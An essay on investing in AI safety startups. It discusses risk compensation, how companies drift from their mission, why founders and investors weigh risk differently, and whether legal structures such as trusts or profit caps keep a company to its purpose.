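Ralston argues that safety makes progress possible. People board aircraft because flying is safe, and companies do business online because they trust their security. He expects AI development to stall unless somebody reduces its risks. His argument gives people who fear AI a reason to worry about safety companies. If firms are reluctant to give AI more power because it often makes mistakes, a product that fixes those mistakes removes a reason for their caution. This is the same problem as risk compensation, except that the toolmaker's customers take the extra risk.

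Suppose a tool cuts the expected harm from each use of AI by 40%. If customers respond by using AI twice as much, total harm rises by 20%. The tool reduces total harm only if use grows by less than 67%. More use also brings benefits, so the world might still be better off, even if a funder who wanted to reduce harm did not achieve that goal.

Whether this happens depends on the product. Ralston's fund has invested in Chimera Cybersecurity, which defends small businesses against digital attacks. Its customers mostly need protection from other people, so the product gives AI developers little reason to speed up. The AI Underwriting Company, another of his investments, develops insurance standards for AI agents to give firms more confidence in deploying them. That could make reckless firms pay higher premiums, or it could just increase the number of agents. Lucid Computing can prove where in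 the world an AI system is running. Businesses may want this for ordinary reasons, but it might also help governments enforce an international agreement on AI.

### A short record of safety companies

The other charge against safety companies is that they drift from reducing risk to doing whatever pays. The table compares these three companies with two frontier developers and Coordinal Research, a small venture that automates safety research.

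| Company | What it set out to do | Who it serves | Sign of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | build AGI that benefits all of humanity | the public and businesses | planned in 2024 to end its non-profit's control of the business |
| Anthropic | make the industry safer from the frontier | mostly businesses | dropped its pledge to pause in 2026 |
| Lucid Computing | prove where AI is running | organizations that use AI | none reported |
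| AI Underwriting Company | set insurance standards for AI agents | firms that deploy agents | none reported |
| Chimera Cybersecurity | stop attacks in real time | small businesses | none reported |
| Coordinal Research | automate safety research | safety researchers | moved away from being a startup, towards non-profit status, in 2025 |

The record so far doesn't settle the argument. The clearest signs of drift come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which need enormous sums of money to build frontier AI, so their history is weak evidence about a company that sells insurance standards. The toolmakers' clean record is also weak evidence, because they are young and Ralston, who vouches for them, owns part of them. He names no customers and gives no figures for sales or attacks prevented.

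A fair test would track every company founded to improve AI safety in a given year, including those that closed, and check after five years who owned each one and what it sold. No such list seems to exist, so nobody can say whether drift is normal.

### Why a founder should not think like an investor

Some drift comes from investors. Suppose a safety company could keep selling its current tool and be worth $20 million for certain. Or it could switch to general AI research, with a 5% chance of being worth $1 billion and a 95% chance of being worthless. The switch has an expected value of $50 million, so an investor will usually favor it.

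An investor with a hundred such companies can accept the risk of switching. If the bets are independent, a hundred companies that switch have only about a 4% chance of earning less in total than a hundred that stay steady. The founder has only one company, so switching brings a 95% chance of ending up with nothing.

A founder who cares only about doing good might accept those odds, as one of many people taking similar risks. But the investor's calculation is about money and leaves out the harm to everyone else if the company hastens dangerous AI. Suppose the steady tool does 1 unit of good, while a successful switch would do 10 units of harm and a failed one would do nothing. The switch has the higher expected profit, but its expected value to the world is −0.5. The founder should switch only if doing so would also increase the expected good, which the investor has little reason to consider.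 The early investor in Anthropic observed that outside AI, people almost never worry that a startup might be net negative.

### Whether a legal form can hold a company to its purpose

Founders sometimes try to resist this pressure by writing their purpose into the company's structure. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss examines three ways to do this and is skeptical of all of them.

The first is to give control to outsiders with no financial interest, as Anthropic did with its trust. Weiss points out that whoever provides the money or computing power can still pressure the outsiders, who may give in if the company would otherwise fail. Outsiders also know less about the technology than the founders do, so they may miss a danger even when they have no incentive to ignore it.

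OpenAI tried the second option, capping investors' profits. But large technology companies often invest to get early access to new products, and a profit cap doesn't affect that motive. Weiss also thinks a cap can backfire, because owners who gain little from the company's later success have less reason to give up money now for safety that benefits the company later.

The third is to choose an unusual type of company, such as a public benefit corporation. Weiss considers the advantage small, because directors of an ordinary Delaware company can already put safety first if they can plausibly connect it to long-term value. An unusual structure may also deter the investors and staff that a careful company needs.

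He argues persuasively that these forms guarantee little, though a weak protection may still be worth having if it is easy to adopt. For a small toolmaker, the choice of product and investors probably matters more than the charter. A company that sells defenses to small businesses cannot easily become a frontier developer, and investors who would be satisfied with a $20 million company won't push it to try.

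### What an observer would have to learn about a toolmaker

A company that sells safety tools is easier to judge than Anthropic, and its mistakes are easier to reverse. Customers can uninstall the product, and the owners can close the business without changing the pace of AI development if the company has not done capabilities research. Critics and defenders of such companies mostly disagree about whether AI's failures are limiting dangerous uses or only inconvenient ones.

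An observer would need to know whether the tool prevents harm that a rival's product would not, whether customers deploy more AI because of it, and what the company sells after a few years under pressure to grow. Much of this is measurable. A company with a waiting list could randomly choose which customers get the tool first, then compare their security incidents and AI use with those of customers still waiting. This would provide a control group, which most AI safety work lacks. The comparison would not measure the tool's effect on the race between frontier developers, but that effect is probably small for most tools.

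Ralston describes no such trial. Investors have little reason to pay for one, because they can judge a company by its sales, but a charitable funder could require one as a condition of a grant.
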